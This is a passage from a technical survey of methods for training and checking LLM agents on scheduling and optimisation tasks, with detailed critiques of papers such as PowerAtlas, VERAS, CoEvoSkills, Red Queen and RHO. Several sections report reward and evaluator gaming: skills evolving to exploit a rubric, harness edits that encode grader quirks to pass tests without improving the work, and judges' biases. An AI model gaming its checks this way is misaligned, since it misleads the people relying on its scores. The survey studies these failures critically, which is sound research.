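RiVER gives the same −1 to a program that narrowly breaks a rule and to one that crashes. If a model almost never produces a feasible answer, a graded penalty may be more useful, because it favours the attempt that comes closer to being feasible. *PowerAtlas* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a graded penalty to train models to plan a day's work for an electricity grid and four data centres together. The model must decide where and when to run 37 computing tasks, or drop them, and set the hourly output of five generators. Every task it places adds to the demand the generators must meet.

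Training began with imitation of schedules that Gurobi, a commercial solver, had proved optimal. GRPO followed, with half the reward for the tasks served and half for the power plan. The power half was

power quality = min(1, reference cost / (cost + λV)),

where V is the mismatch between supply and demand and λ is the penalty for each unit of it. An unreadable answer earned −0.5. Because both the imitation and the reference cost depended on solved problems, *PowerAtlas* doesn't show that a model can learn such a task without reference solutions. It does show how far a penalty on violations can take a model towards feasibility.

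Average violations fell by 89% to 98% on the three models tested. For Falcon3-3B, they fell from 11,079 megawatt-hours to 217 on 40 problems. Imitation without GRPO reduced them to 682, while GRPO without imitation reduced them only to 10,730. The untrained Falcon3-3B produced a usable power plan on only three of the 40 problems. GRPO compared two attempts at a time and could learn nothing when both were unreadable.

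Yet none of the 120 schedules from the trained models (40 from each) passed a strict check of the format, the tasks and the hourly power balance. Only 54 had a valid format, and all 54 broke limits on how quickly a generator may change its output or how soon it may switch on or off. The training reward did not check those limits. Jiang and colleagues also used the same 40 problems to choose which version of each model to report, so even the average improvements may be somewhat overstated. A conventional solver with a 20-second limit passed the hourly grid and task checks on all 40 problems.

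The form of the reward probably contributed to the remaining violations. A plan that serves more tasks but leaves a small power shortage can score higher than a feasible plan that drops those tasks. One remedy would be to score violations by severity only until the model produces some feasible plans, and then rank every feasible plan above every infeasible one.

A single total score can also hide poor results on some kinds of task. On the ten problems used to compare the original and trained Qwen3-4B, the trained model served 91.8% of high-priority tasks, up from 52.5%, but only 3.1% of low-priority tasks, down from 56.0%. This is consistent with the reward formula, which gave more weight to valuable tasks, but an operator might not want this result.

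### Learning without changing the weights

An agent can also use feedback without any training. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM-Based Reasoning for Multiobjective HPC Job Scheduling*, Jadhav, Deelman and colleagues (2025) built an agent that schedules jobs on a simulated supercomputer with 256 nodes and 2,048 gigabytes of memory. At each decision, the language model reads the free resources, the waiting jobs and a scratchpad of earlier decisions. It writes out its reasoning, then chooses to start a job, fit a smaller job into a gap, wait or stop.

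A simulator checks each choice against the limits before carrying it out. If the model tries to start a job that needs more memory than is free, the simulator rejects the action and adds a written explanation to the scratchpad, which the model reads at its next decision. The agent can therefore propose an impossible action without harming the schedule. The explanation is also more informative than a reward of −1, because it names the limit that the action broke.

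On a varied set of 100 jobs, agents based on Claude 3.7 and O4-Mini achieved about 1.4 times the throughput of first come, first served scheduling. OR-Tools, a conventional optimisation package from Google, made fuller use of the machine than the agents did but left jobs waiting longer. The agents were also slow, taking one to two hours to schedule 100 jobs, according to Jadhav and colleagues.

These results don't show that the agent learned much from the explanations, because the study never ran it without them. Much of the performance could come from the model's general ability to fit jobs into the available space. The explanations cover only feasibility. The agent never receives a score for its schedule, so it has to balance speed, fairness and utilisation using the descriptions in its prompt. Whatever it learns lasts only as long as the scratchpad.

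Evolutionary program search produces a program that people can reuse. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows. The system puts programs from a database into prompts, language models propose changes, and the evaluator runs and ranks the results. Only correct, high-ranking programs enter the database for use in later prompts.

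The language models' weights stay fixed throughout. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with TTT-Discover, which adapts the weights to each problem. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), most of the programs that AlphaEvolve improves are themselves search procedures, so one suggestion from the language model can lead to a long automatic search that needs no further calls to the model.

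Both of the problems that RiVER addresses can arise here too. Variants of one successful program could fill the database and crowd out a different approach that needs more development. AlphaEvolve therefore uses techniques that preserve variety. Island models let several populations develop apart, and MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, for example in each range of program length. Scale dominance depends on the evaluator. If the evaluator averages raw scores over instances of very different sizes, the search will prefer P1 to P2 just as GRPO did. (A search this persistent may also exploit flaws in the evaluator, which is a larger subject.)

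Google DeepMind (2025) reported that one of AlphaEvolve's early uses produced a simple scheduling rule for Borg, the software that assigns work to machines in Google's data centres, and that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds that FM Logistic, a logistics company, improved its routing efficiency by 10.4% over an already optimised solution. In another project, AlphaEvolve helped a neural network find feasible solutions to a power-grid problem over 88% of the time, up from 14%. These are Google DeepMind's own figures. They measure improvement over an earlier method, so a 10.4% gain could leave the routes either near the optimum or far from it.

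Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced general access to AlphaEvolve in July 2026, in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, follows the same approach and has been tested on problems including flow-shop scheduling, bin packing and the travelling salesman problem.

Some recent systems make the loop more complex, while others simplify it. In most earlier systems, the language model by default writes each candidate in a single request and cannot run it. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) instead uses an agent that runs its own experiments between formal evaluations, before it submits a program. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) has no database or islands. It uses one script that keeps only the best program so far and calls the language model once per round. According to its title, this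 method set ten records for $28, on problems where the record is the best published packing of circles. If that simple loop is enough, a reliable scorer may matter more than a complex loop, at least on problems that are quick to score.

### A ranking always has a winner

All methods that learn from comparisons rank the best of 16 attempts first, even if all 16 are poor. Take the consultant who has eight hours and could earn 67. If the best schedule in a group serves only request B, worth 27, RiVER gives it the full +1. In another group, a schedule that serves both A and B also gets +1. The reward shows which attempt to imitate but not how far it is from the optimum.

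RiVER's average reward is therefore a poor measure of progress. When all 16 programs are feasible and none tie, their rewards add up to 0.5, an average of about 0.03. The average rises early in training as failures become rarer, then stays near 0.03 whether or not the programs improve.

Even the best program found can leave strategies untried. In the drifting-points problem, the best programs from both raw-score training and RiVER make every bond at time zero. Neither uses the later time steps, when points may have drifted closer together and could be bonded for a better score. If no program in a group tries waiting, comparing the programs in that group can't show whether waiting would help.

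Relative scores are also hard to compare over time, because they depend on who else is competing. Some AtCoder contests record each submission's raw objective score, while others score it relative to the other entrants. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) excluded all twelve relatively scored contests from its analysis of human contestants' progress during long contests, because their recorded scores failed a validity check.

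To measure progress on a fixed scale, a developer needs reference scores that don't come from the agent's own attempts. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) provides three for each of its machine-learning competitions: the score from doing nothing useful, the score that would have won a gold medal against the human entrants, and the perfect score. For a scheduler, the score from first come, first served could mark the bottom of the scale, and an upper bound on the score could mark the top. The agent would still learn from attempts selected by rank, and the scale would show whether its best attempts were getting closer to the upper bound.

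## Can the agent build its own checker?

People supplied the evaluators for RiVER and AlphaEvolve. A coding agent might write its own evaluator when nobody has supplied one. But an agent that misreads a requirement when writing the solution tends to misread it the same way when writing the test, so the wrong solution passes.

### The same mistake in the solution and the test

In an operations research example from *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to schedule 36 surgeries across 12 operating blocks. The rooms shared one robotic scope, so no two surgeries could use it at the same time, counting the turnaround between patients. The agent left this rule out of both its scheduling program and the checks it wrote for the program's output. The resulting schedule gave the scope to overlapping surgeries. It passed the agent's checks but failed an independent evaluation.

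Ma and colleagues call this a correlated specification error, and it is harder to catch than an ordinary bug. If a program adds up hours wrongly, a test that adds them separately will usually expose the mistake. But a test can't reveal that the program lacks a rule if the test lacks it too. More tests don't help unless one of them covers the missing rule.

How much a self-written checker is worth therefore depends on how it does on the cases that the agent got wrong:

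share of solutions that are bad and pass = share that break a rule × share of those that the checker passes.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 20 of every 100 schedules because it missed that rule, and its checker misses a fifth of all rules. If the agent and the checker miss rules for unrelated reasons, the checker passes 4 of the 20 bad schedules, and adding a second unrelated checker would cut that to about 1. But if they miss rules for the same reason, such as a rule appearing only in a footnote, the checker might pass 16 of the 20, and a second copy of it would pass mostly the same 16. The false-positive rate, meaning the share of bad schedules that the checker passes, is then 80% instead of 20%, although the checker may cover just as many rules overall.

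Optimisation makes the problem worse, because a missing rule usually allows a higher score. For example, leaving one conflict out of the consultant's problem raised the best score from 67 to 81. If a loop compares candidates by score and the checker omits the same rule, the loop will select the candidate that omits it.

### Checks tied to the task's requirements

VERAS is a harness around a general coding agent. It checks the finished schedule against the original task description and data, instead of relying on the agent's account of what the program does. This check has three parts.

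A structural review checks that the output has the required files, fields and data types. Programs called observers then recompute individual constraints from the task data and report any violation, with the affected records and, where possible, its size. Each observer records which constraints it covers, so the harness can distinguish "no violation found" from "not checked". In a task about scheduling air taxis, for example, the observer examined 33 aircraft timelines and found no violations of the release-time, turnaround, overlap or location constraints, but this doesn't show whether the schedule met the task's other rules.

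Where the observers leave gaps, VERAS starts a separate model session called the isolated challenger. It receives the task, the candidate schedule and the observers' findings. It looks for a counterexample but cannot edit anything. Its report identifies a rule, the records that break it, the observed values and the limit. For the hospital, the report would name the scope rule and two operations with overlapping times. Anyone could confirm this in a minute, just as they could add up the hours in a certificate of infeasibility.

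The harness uses these findings in three stages, always in the same order: it repairs violations, audits whatever the observers have not covered, and then prompts the agent to improve the objective score. It rejects any revision that makes the output format or the known violations worse. In the last stage, it also rejects any revision with a detected violation. This rule protects feasibility but doesn't require the objective score to improve, so a feasible revision can replace a schedule with a better score.

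Ma and colleagues tested VERAS on ORAgentBench, a set of 107 operations-research tasks with a hidden evaluator. To pass a task, an answer must be feasible and score above 0.4 for quality on a scale set by a reference solution. With GPT-5.4, VERAS passed 46 tasks, compared with a published result of 38 for the same model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Average feasibility rose from 0.57 to 0.67, and passes on the 34 hard tasks rose from 7 to 12.

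This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers inspected failures on these same tasks while developing the harness, and they neither reran Codex nor matched the amount of computation. Chance could also account for part of the eight-task difference. Across 117 logged task stages, VERAS repaired the structure of the output 15 times but reduced a measured constraint violation only three times.

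The evidence for the challenger comes mostly from a test on six hard tasks. The full system passed five, the version without observers three, and the version without the challenger none. However, the full system's five passes come from the original run, and the other versions ran later. VERAS passed only 12 of the 34 hard tasks overall, so these six are unusually favourable to it, and the full system would probably pass fewer of them in a rerun. Ma and colleagues call the test too small to measure what each part contributes.

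They also report industrial results that show how much single runs vary. In one run, VERAS placed 625,191 computing tasks in two data centres, with peak traffic between them 10% lower than with Codex alone. In another run on the same problem, VERAS's peak was 27% higher than Codex's.

### A tester that cannot see the reasoning

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) takes the separation further. Its agent builds a skill (a package of instructions, scripts and reference material) for a particular task. A second session with the same model acts as the verifier. It sees the task instruction, the input data, the background documents and the files the skill produced, but not the first session's reasoning or the skill's code.

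The loop runs as follows.

1. The generator writes a skill and runs it.
2. The verifier writes tests for the output.
3. If a test fails, the verifier explains the likely cause and suggests a repair. The generator revises the skill while the tests stay fixed.
4. If every test passes, a hidden set of ground-truth tests runs the skill in a clean environment. The two sessions learn only whether it passed.
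5. If it failed, the verifier has to write more demanding tests without knowing what went wrong.

The loop stops after a full pass, five rounds of hidden tests or 15 repairs. Neither session has access to the content of the hidden tests, but the loop depends on them, so CoEvoSkills does not learn entirely without ground truth.

On 85 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 30.6% without a skill and about the same share with its first, untested skill. The pass rate rose to 44% in round 2, 63% in round 3 and 75% by round 5. Skills written by people gave 53.5%, which the model's own skills had passed by round 3. In the final evaluation, the pass rate averaged 71.1% over five runs.

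The researchers also ran the system with parts removed, once for each version:

| Condition | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skill | 30.6% |
| Background documents only | 42.4% |
| Documents and up to five hidden pass-or-fail results, no verifier | 41.1% |
| Full system | 71.1% |

The hidden test results gave no benefit without the verifier. The verifier's tests gave the agent specific faults to repair, which a bare "failed" does not. The third row also shows that repeated attempts at the hidden tests don't explain the gain. But the table has no row for the verifier without the hidden tests, which is the condition a developer with no ground truth would face. The closest comparison is a baseline that reached 34.1%, in which one session drafted, tested and revised its own skills and a second session used them.

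In one task, the agent and the verifier worked in separate sessions and shared no reasoning, but they chose the same method and missed the same fault. The agent had to find a planet's orbital period from measurements of a star's brightness, and it used a standard method called box least squares. The verifier used that method on the same data and accepted any period within 1% of its own. The agent's answer passed all 15 of the verifier's tests but failed one of the four hidden tests because it was not accurate to five decimal places.

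The agent later switched to a more accurate method and got 3.24156 days. The verifier's old method gave 3.24158, so the verifier marked the better answer as an error. Zhang, Fan and colleagues conclude that a verifier cannot infer how much precision the hidden tests require. Yet they also describe the task as calling for five decimal places. If the instruction stated this requirement, the verifier tested it too loosely.

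Separate sessions do remove some shared errors. A verifier that never reads the generator's argument can't accept a bad step because the argument for it sounds convincing, and it won't forget a rule just because the generator forgot it halfway through a long session. But the two sessions have the same weights and read the same documents. If a sentence is ambiguous, both will probably take the likelier reading. A different model might share fewer of these habits. (Models may also favour their own work when they compare outputs without tests, which is a separate problem.)

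### A metric fitted to ten examples

A few trusted examples can partly replace the hidden tests. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built on this idea, Double Ratchet, which has two loops. One improves a metric, and the other uses that metric to improve an agent's skills.

The metric is a set of small detectors, each of which checks an output for one drawback. For the tenant's letter, one detector might check for a missing deadline and another for a statute that doesn't exist. The system builds the metric in four steps.

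1. An evolutionary search adds, revises and retires detectors and tries different combinations of them.
2. It favours combinations whose verdicts agree with an anchor set of ten items.
3. It also takes account of consensus over outputs that have no labels.
4. An audit compares the resulting metric with a second anchor set that the search never reads.

The skill loop then creates, revises and retires skills based on the metric. A person can inspect the detectors and see which defects lowered a score, which is harder with an LLM judge that returns a single grade.

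Ten examples are very few to fit a metric to. If the labels are yes or no, a detector that answers at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. A search that tries 1,000 such detectors has a 62% chance of finding at least one that matches them all. Real detectors aren't random, but the search is still likely to find some that fit the ten items by luck. Consensus should help remove these, because a detector that fits by luck tends to disagree with the others on new outputs. The held-out anchor shows whether any of them remain.

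But consensus can't replace the labels, because detectors that never find a fault agree with one another on every output. The metric collapsed into this kind of empty detector when Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed the safeguards based on the anchor set, but not when they removed the evolutionary lifecycle that manages the detectors. The few labels therefore mattered more to the system's stability than the lifecycle did.

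To measure success, the researchers ran the same skill loop with the best signal available and compared the gains on held-out tasks:

lift retained = gain with the evolved metric / gain with the reference signal.

If a score starts at 50 and the reference signal raises it to 60, a metric that raises it to 58.8 has retained 88% of the gain. Across programming, database queries and report writing, Double Ratchet retained between 88% and 110%. A figure above 100% doesn't mean that the metric was better than the ground truth, because two runs of a loop can differ by luck and the reference signal for reports was only the best available rubric. The ratio also doesn't show how large the gain was, since a metric can retain all of a very small one.

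On reports, the skills evolved to exploit the rubric. An independent judge outside the loop detected this, and adding or changing one detector fixed it. A judge given the task then preferred the evolved reports to the originals in 77% of pairs, excluding ties. The metric was easy to repair because it consisted of small parts, but finding the flaw required a check outside the metric.

### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

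Double Ratchet repaired its report metric after the skills had exploited it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system of the same name that routinely replaces its evaluators. The name refers to the biological hypothesis that species must keep evolving because their competitors do, and to a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. The motivation, according to Cambridge Machine Learning Systems Lab's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), is that a self-improving system's evaluation should improve automatically as the system does.

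The search keeps an archive of workspaces. Each contains the code for agents that do the task, agents that evaluate the results and a meta-agent that edits all of this code. The search runs in epochs. In each one, a single frozen evaluator grades every task agent, so all the grades follow the same standard. Meanwhile, the search develops new evaluators and tests them on an anchor set of labelled examples. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator replaces the current one only if it scores higher on the anchor set.

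To compare two evaluators, the system uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, which is a low percentile of the distribution

Beta(1 + S, 1 + F),

where S and F are the numbers of right and wrong verdicts. Suppose that the current evaluator has 80 right out of 100 and a new one has 9 out of 10. At the fifth percentile their estimates are about 0.73 and 0.64, so the current evaluator stays, although the new one has the higher observed accuracy. Iacob and colleagues also show that if every estimate is within η of the true accuracy on the anchor set, a replacement can be at most 2η less accurate than the evaluator it displaces. With errors of up to three percentage points, it could be six points worse. The guarantee covers accuracy on the anchor set only.

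When the system replaces an evaluator, it deletes every grade that depended on the old one. Suppose one agent passed 16 of 20 tasks under a lenient evaluator and another passed 10 of 20 under a strict one. Keeping both records would favour the first agent, perhaps only because its evaluator was more lenient. The system keeps the agents' outputs, so the new evaluator can grade them without the agents repeating the tasks. To save computation, it regrades an agent's old work only when the search returns to that agent.

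The task agents' results come from two sorts of evidence. The baseline is a similar search with a frozen evaluator.

| Task | Baseline | Red Queen, best agent | What supplied the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair and features (DeepSWE) | 75.0% passed | 82.1% passed | Executable tests |
| Programming exercises (Polyglot) | 69.9% passed | 71.7% passed | Executable tests |
| Writing scientific papers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted | Panel of four model-based reviewers |
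| Writing Olympiad proofs | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 | Panel of three model-based graders |

The coding results are the strongest, but they come from tasks that already have a checker. They show that an evolved code reviewer can provide useful guidance in addition to executable tests.

The method uses human labels to train its evaluators. The proof grader is trained on human grades of International Mathematical Olympiad proofs. It matched those grades more accurately than the baselines did and needed a third as much search as the best baseline grader. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, which describes an earlier version of the work, reports a 9% gain in accuracy. The human grades therefore support the claim that the grader improved, but the evidence that the proofs improved comes from the panel.

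That panel includes the system's own grader. With that grader excluded, the evolved prover scored 4.03, better than the frozen-evaluator search (3.60) and about level with an existing human-designed prover (4.08). It earned full marks on fewer proofs than the human-designed prover, 48.3% against 55.0%.

The paper-writing panel has the same weakness, but average acceptance still rises from 25.7% to 43.7% without the system's own reviewer. The larger problem is that the reviewers hardly agree. They accepted 5%, 40%, 86% and 31% of the best writer's papers, so the 40.5% average is weak evidence of the papers' quality. No human reviewed them. The best writer also used about five times as many search tokens as the baseline, but another writer that used nearly the same number as the baseline reached 38.8%.

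An anchor set can miss a fault in a checker, as happened with paper reviewing. The labels for that task are real accept-or-reject decisions, but the writer agents' papers are AI-generated. The baseline reviewer was more accurate on the labelled papers than the Red Queen reviewer, yet it accepted AI-generated papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected AI-generated papers that a since-replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind of paper and was 80% accurate on the human decisions.

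This removed the leniency, but nobody had shown that the collected papers deserved rejection. An equal acceptance rate also doesn't show that the reviewer is fair, unless the AI-generated papers are as good as the human ones. Human verdicts on a sample of the AI-generated papers would answer both questions. The researchers call the work preliminary, according to the University of Cambridge.

### What has to come from outside the loop

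A loop that changes its own checker needs a way to tell whether the new checker is better. The agent's score can't show this. *DecoEvo*, a method that evolves an agent's skills and its rubrics together, observes that a score may rise because the rubric has become easier to satisfy. For example, if the tenant's rubric no longer requires a deadline, unchanged letters that lack one will score higher.

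The Red Queen system avoids this by choosing evaluators on labelled examples. *SkillCoach* (2026), which evolves rubrics for judging how agents use their skills, similarly tests its rubrics against a human reference. Annotators wrote down which skills and steps each task needed. A model from outside the process then compared the original and evolved rubrics with that reference on 50 cases from ten held-out task families, ignoring whether the agent had completed the task. The evolved rubrics did better on all four measures of quality.

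Some researchers try to avoid using human labels. In *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, a rubric writer earns a reward when its criteria lead a small, frozen judge to rank two answers correctly. The pairs come entirely from the output of the model being trained, and the "correct" ranking is one the system produced itself. This can make a rubric better at distinguishing those answers, but it can't reveal a requirement that has never affected the system's ranking.

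What a developer has to supply depends on where the requirements are. The hospital's rule about the scope was in the task description. To catch that the program left it out, the checker needs the original text and data, and it must run in a separate session from the one that wrote the program, preferably with a different model. Experts don't need to label every schedule, because a counterexample is easy to confirm.

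An agent can't look up in a document whether a legal letter is clear and complete, so a checker for these qualities needs examples that people have judged. Some of those examples need to be hidden from the search, and the examples also need to resemble the agent's current output. Letters written by human advisers may not reveal the faults in an agent's letters, just as decisions on human-written papers did not reveal a reviewer's leniency towards AI-generated papers.

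The café's unwritten rules don't appear in any document or labelled example, so no model in any session will account for them or write tests for them until somebody complains.

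## Can an agent's own comparisons replace a grade?

A checker for the café's rota can test only the rules somebody has written down. A model comparing two rotas may choose the one that doesn't give the same waiter three late closings in a row, even if no rule mentions late closings. Several recent methods therefore have an agent compare its own attempts and learn from the result. Some work well, but a comparison can reveal only what differs between the attempts.

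### What a comparison can detect

Suppose an agent writes two letters about the tenant's deposit, and only one gives the deadline for returning the deposit. A model can prefer that letter if it notices the deadline and sees that it helps, but it would have to know the law and everything else a complete letter needs before it could certify the letter.

Comparisons also avoid the problem of a rating scale that shifts from one answer to the next. *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's ratings of its own answers are often badly calibrated and inconsistent with one another, and that its preferences between two answers are usually more stable.

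A little algebra shows both the strength and the weakness. Let s be the quality that two attempts have in common, and d₁ and d₂ what each adds or loses on its own. The comparison depends on

(s + d₁) − (s + d₂) = d₁ − d₂.

Comparing two answers cancels s, the part they share. That helps when s is hard to grade, but it also hides any error in s. If both letters rely on a repealed statute, the agent still picks one as better, and the tenant gets bad advice whichever it picks.

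More attempts help only if some of them avoid the error. Suppose an agent scheduling the hospital's surgeries forgets the shared scope in half of its attempts, independently each time. It will forget the scope in all three of three attempts 12.5% of the time, and otherwise at least one attempt will account for it. If the agent forgets the scope in 90% of its attempts, the chance of forgetting it in all three rises to 73%. Misreadings tend to recur across attempts, as they do in self-written tests, while slips tend to vary. Comparisons should therefore be most useful on tasks that the agent sometimes gets right.

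### Improving a harness from past attempts

*Evolving Agents in the Dark* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Retrospective Harness Optimization (RHO), which uses comparisons instead of grades to improve an agent's harness. RHO works from records of tasks the agent has already attempted. In the experiments, GPT-5.5, running inside Codex, did every job in the loop. One round went as follows.

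1. The model read the record of each past task, rated the task's difficulty from 0 to 10 and described in general terms what made it hard.
2. An algorithm chose ten tasks that were both difficult and different from one another.
3. The agent attempted each of the ten tasks three more times with its current harness.
4. For each task, the model examined the three attempts and wrote a diagnosis of what the harness should fix.
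5. The model edited the harness three times independently, using all ten diagnoses, to produce three candidates.
6. The agent attempted the ten tasks again with each candidate. The model compared each new attempt with one from the original harness and gave a score from −10 to +10.
7. The candidate with the highest average score replaced the original harness, provided that its average was above zero.

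The whole round took 103 agent calls: 30 attempts, 10 diagnoses, 3 edits, 30 further attempts and 30 comparisons.

The algorithm in step 2 is a determinantal point process, a way of choosing sets that favours heavily weighted items and penalises similar ones. For two tasks with weights a and b (based on difficulty) and similarity s, the chance of choosing the pair is proportional to

a²b²(1 − s²).

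A pair of the hardest tasks, each with weight 1, scores 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9. If one of them is instead paired with an easier task, with weight 0.7 and similarity 0.2, the pair scores 0.47. The algorithm therefore tends to avoid choosing many versions of the same problem. When Pan and colleagues chose tasks by difficulty alone or by variety alone, the resulting harness did worse than one built from randomly chosen tasks.

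The diagnosis in step 4 combines two kinds of evidence. Self-validation checks a single attempt against the task and what the environment returned, to find wrong tool calls, false assumptions and stopping too early. Self-consistency compares the three attempts to find disagreements that matter, such as different plans or final answers. A disagreement means at least one attempt probably went wrong, and it shows where to look for the error.

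The researchers then measured the new harness on tasks the loop had not used. They also tested three methods that store experience without grades. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a running file of useful facts and procedures, ReasoningBank stores reasoning patterns and retrieves the relevant ones, and Sleep-time Compute condenses past attempts into notes. All had roughly the same number of agent calls.

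| Method | SWE-Bench Pro (long software tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | GAIA-2 (simulated knowledge work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Codex | 59% | 71% | 29% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 62% | 73% | 30% |
| ReasoningBank | 61% | 73% | 28% |
| Sleep-time Compute | 64% | 73% | 32% |
| RHO | 78% | 76% | 37% |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is 19 tasks out of 100, more than chance would normally produce. The gains on Terminal-Bench 2 (about three tasks out of 59) and GAIA-2 (eight out of 100) are small enough that luck could explain much of either. GAIA-2's grader also relies on a language model, which in these experiments was again GPT-5.5. The SWE-Bench Pro result is therefore by far the best evidence.

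### Where RHO's gain came from

Pan and colleagues tested all three candidate harnesses from each benchmark, which shows how well the final comparison chose among them. On SWE-Bench Pro, the candidates averaged 79% and the chosen one scored 78%. The lowest scored 73%, so the model passed over a candidate that must have scored about 86%. On the other two benchmarks, the model chose the best of the three, gaining two or three points over a random choice. Most of the improvement therefore came from the edits, while choosing among the finished harnesses added little, and nothing on SWE-Bench Pro, where the improvement was largest.

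The edits in turn depended on the diagnoses. The researchers removed each kind of evidence and repeated the process. In the last version below, they gave the editing model the raw records of the attempts without a diagnosis.

| Version | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2 | GAIA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full diagnosis | 78% | 76% | 37% |
| Without self-consistency | 56% | 75% | 27% |
| Without self-validation | 70% | 73% | 30% |
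| Raw records only | 60% | 75% | 29% |

Without self-consistency, the SWE-Bench Pro result fell slightly below the original 59%. Comparing attempts seems to have been essential on that benchmark, though mainly for finding faults rather than picking a winner. The differences on Terminal-Bench 2 are too small to interpret, because three candidates built from identical diagnoses differed by about five points.

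The new harnesses contained instructions, skills and small programs. On the software tasks, the agent noted that the tools for the Go programming language were in an unusual folder, and that its changes often failed to apply unless it deleted Python's cache files before submitting them. It wrote a program to check for both problems. It also began to verify its work more often. Most of the gain came from long tasks.

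Some of this is knowledge of the test setup. Pan and colleagues describe the skills as recording quirks of the grader or the environment that had caused earlier failures. Deleting the cache files gets a repair graded without improving it. The held-out tasks came from the same benchmark and had the same quirks, so the score rose. An agent that always works in one company's systems would benefit in the same way, but the 19 points shouldn't be read as a gain in general programming skill.

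The model doing the comparison in RHO also had evidence beyond its own opinion, because it could read the errors a coding agent gets when it runs a program. A model comparing two letters to a landlord would have no such evidence.

The comparison with a method that does use grades is still encouraging. Meta-Harness also rewrites an agent's harness, but keeps the version that passes the most labelled validation tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, one round of Meta-Harness took 41 agent calls and reached 62%, while ten rounds took 320 calls and reached 80%. Pan and colleagues describe the single round as matching RHO's budget, although RHO used two and a half times as many calls. The fairest reading is that one RHO run, without labels, came within two tasks of the ten-round Meta-Harness run, which used labels and three times as many calls.

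Even fewer comparisons may be enough. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare each revised harness only with the version before it, so each round takes one new attempt and one comparison per task. Comparing ten harnesses with one another would take ten attempts and 45 comparisons per task. They justify comparing only successive versions by assuming that every harness has a hidden quality, and that the chance of one beating another depends on their difference in quality. A revision that would win more than half of its comparisons with its predecessor is then the better of the two. A single comparison may still favor the worse harness, so they give the editing model the whole history of results.

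After two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a revised harness won 20 of 30 comparisons against the same model at its maximum reasoning effort. LLM judges applied the same six criteria for both the revisions and the final results, on tasks that a language model had written from job advertisements. The "hidden quality" in this argument is therefore whatever the judge tends to prefer. The experiment shows that a few comparisons can move a harness towards a judge's preferences, but not whether a person would prefer the results.

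Lee, Xu and colleagues also cite a finding that automatic harness search doesn't consistently beat making more attempts on the same budget. RHO's 103 calls could likewise have gone toward extra attempts. But a developer only has to run the search once to get a better harness, while extra attempts add calls to every later task.

### Turning noisy preferences into a ranking

RHO averages ten comparisons for each candidate. With dozens of candidates, a developer has to decide which pairs are worth comparing and how to combine the results. Karlekar and colleagues built Duel-Evolve to do both. It improves the answer to one problem at a time, using the same model to write and judge the candidates.

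The method combines the results with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Each candidate i has an unknown strength θᵢ, and

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

A candidate has a 50% chance of beating one of equal strength, a 73% chance if it leads by 1 and an 88% chance if it leads by 2. The strengths also predict results between candidates that have never been compared. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A should beat C 88% of the time. The method starts by assuming that every candidate is about average, then finds the strengths that best fit all the results so far and estimates how uncertain each one is.

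It then uses Thompson sampling to decide which candidates to compare. For each candidate, it draws a random strength from the range of plausible values and pairs the candidates with the highest draws. Take three candidates:

| Candidate | Estimated strength | Uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Y | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Z | −1.0 | 0.3 |

Y has been in few comparisons and may well be the best, so its draw exceeds X's about 36% of the time. Z's draw almost never exceeds either. Nearly every new comparison will therefore be between X and Y, so the budget goes to comparisons that can still change the outcome. The method chooses the parents of new candidates in a similar way and shows these parents to the model with their estimated strengths.

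The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, and the method discards the result unless the same candidate wins both times. This removes false data from a judge that always prefers the first answer.

Karlekar and colleagues tested Duel-Evolve with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. On 150 multiple-choice problems from MathBench, a 4-billion-parameter model started at 57% accuracy. It reached 90% after ten rounds and 94% by round 64, at least 20 points above the best alternative. One alternative used the same pairwise judging to choose among independent answers but didn't write new ones from the winners. Its accuracy stayed flat, so the gain on these problems needed both the judging and the rewriting.

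On 99 programming problems, a larger Gemma model reached 37.4%, 11 or 12 points above the other iterative methods, depending on the version of the paper. Choosing among independent programs by pairwise judging also did fairly well. This second experiment included outside feedback, since every iterative method could use the one to four public tests that came with each problem.

The statistics in Duel-Evolve average out a judge's noise but reinforce its biases. If the judge prefers confident answers, every comparison adds to the evidence for the most confident candidate, and the model then writes more answers like it. Karlekar and colleagues call this the method's main limitation and expect it to be worse for summaries, dialogue and creative writing. Swapping the order of two answers removes the judge's bias toward a position, but it doesn't remove a bias toward confidence, because changing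 how confident an answer sounds means rewriting it.

### Breaking a vague request into parts

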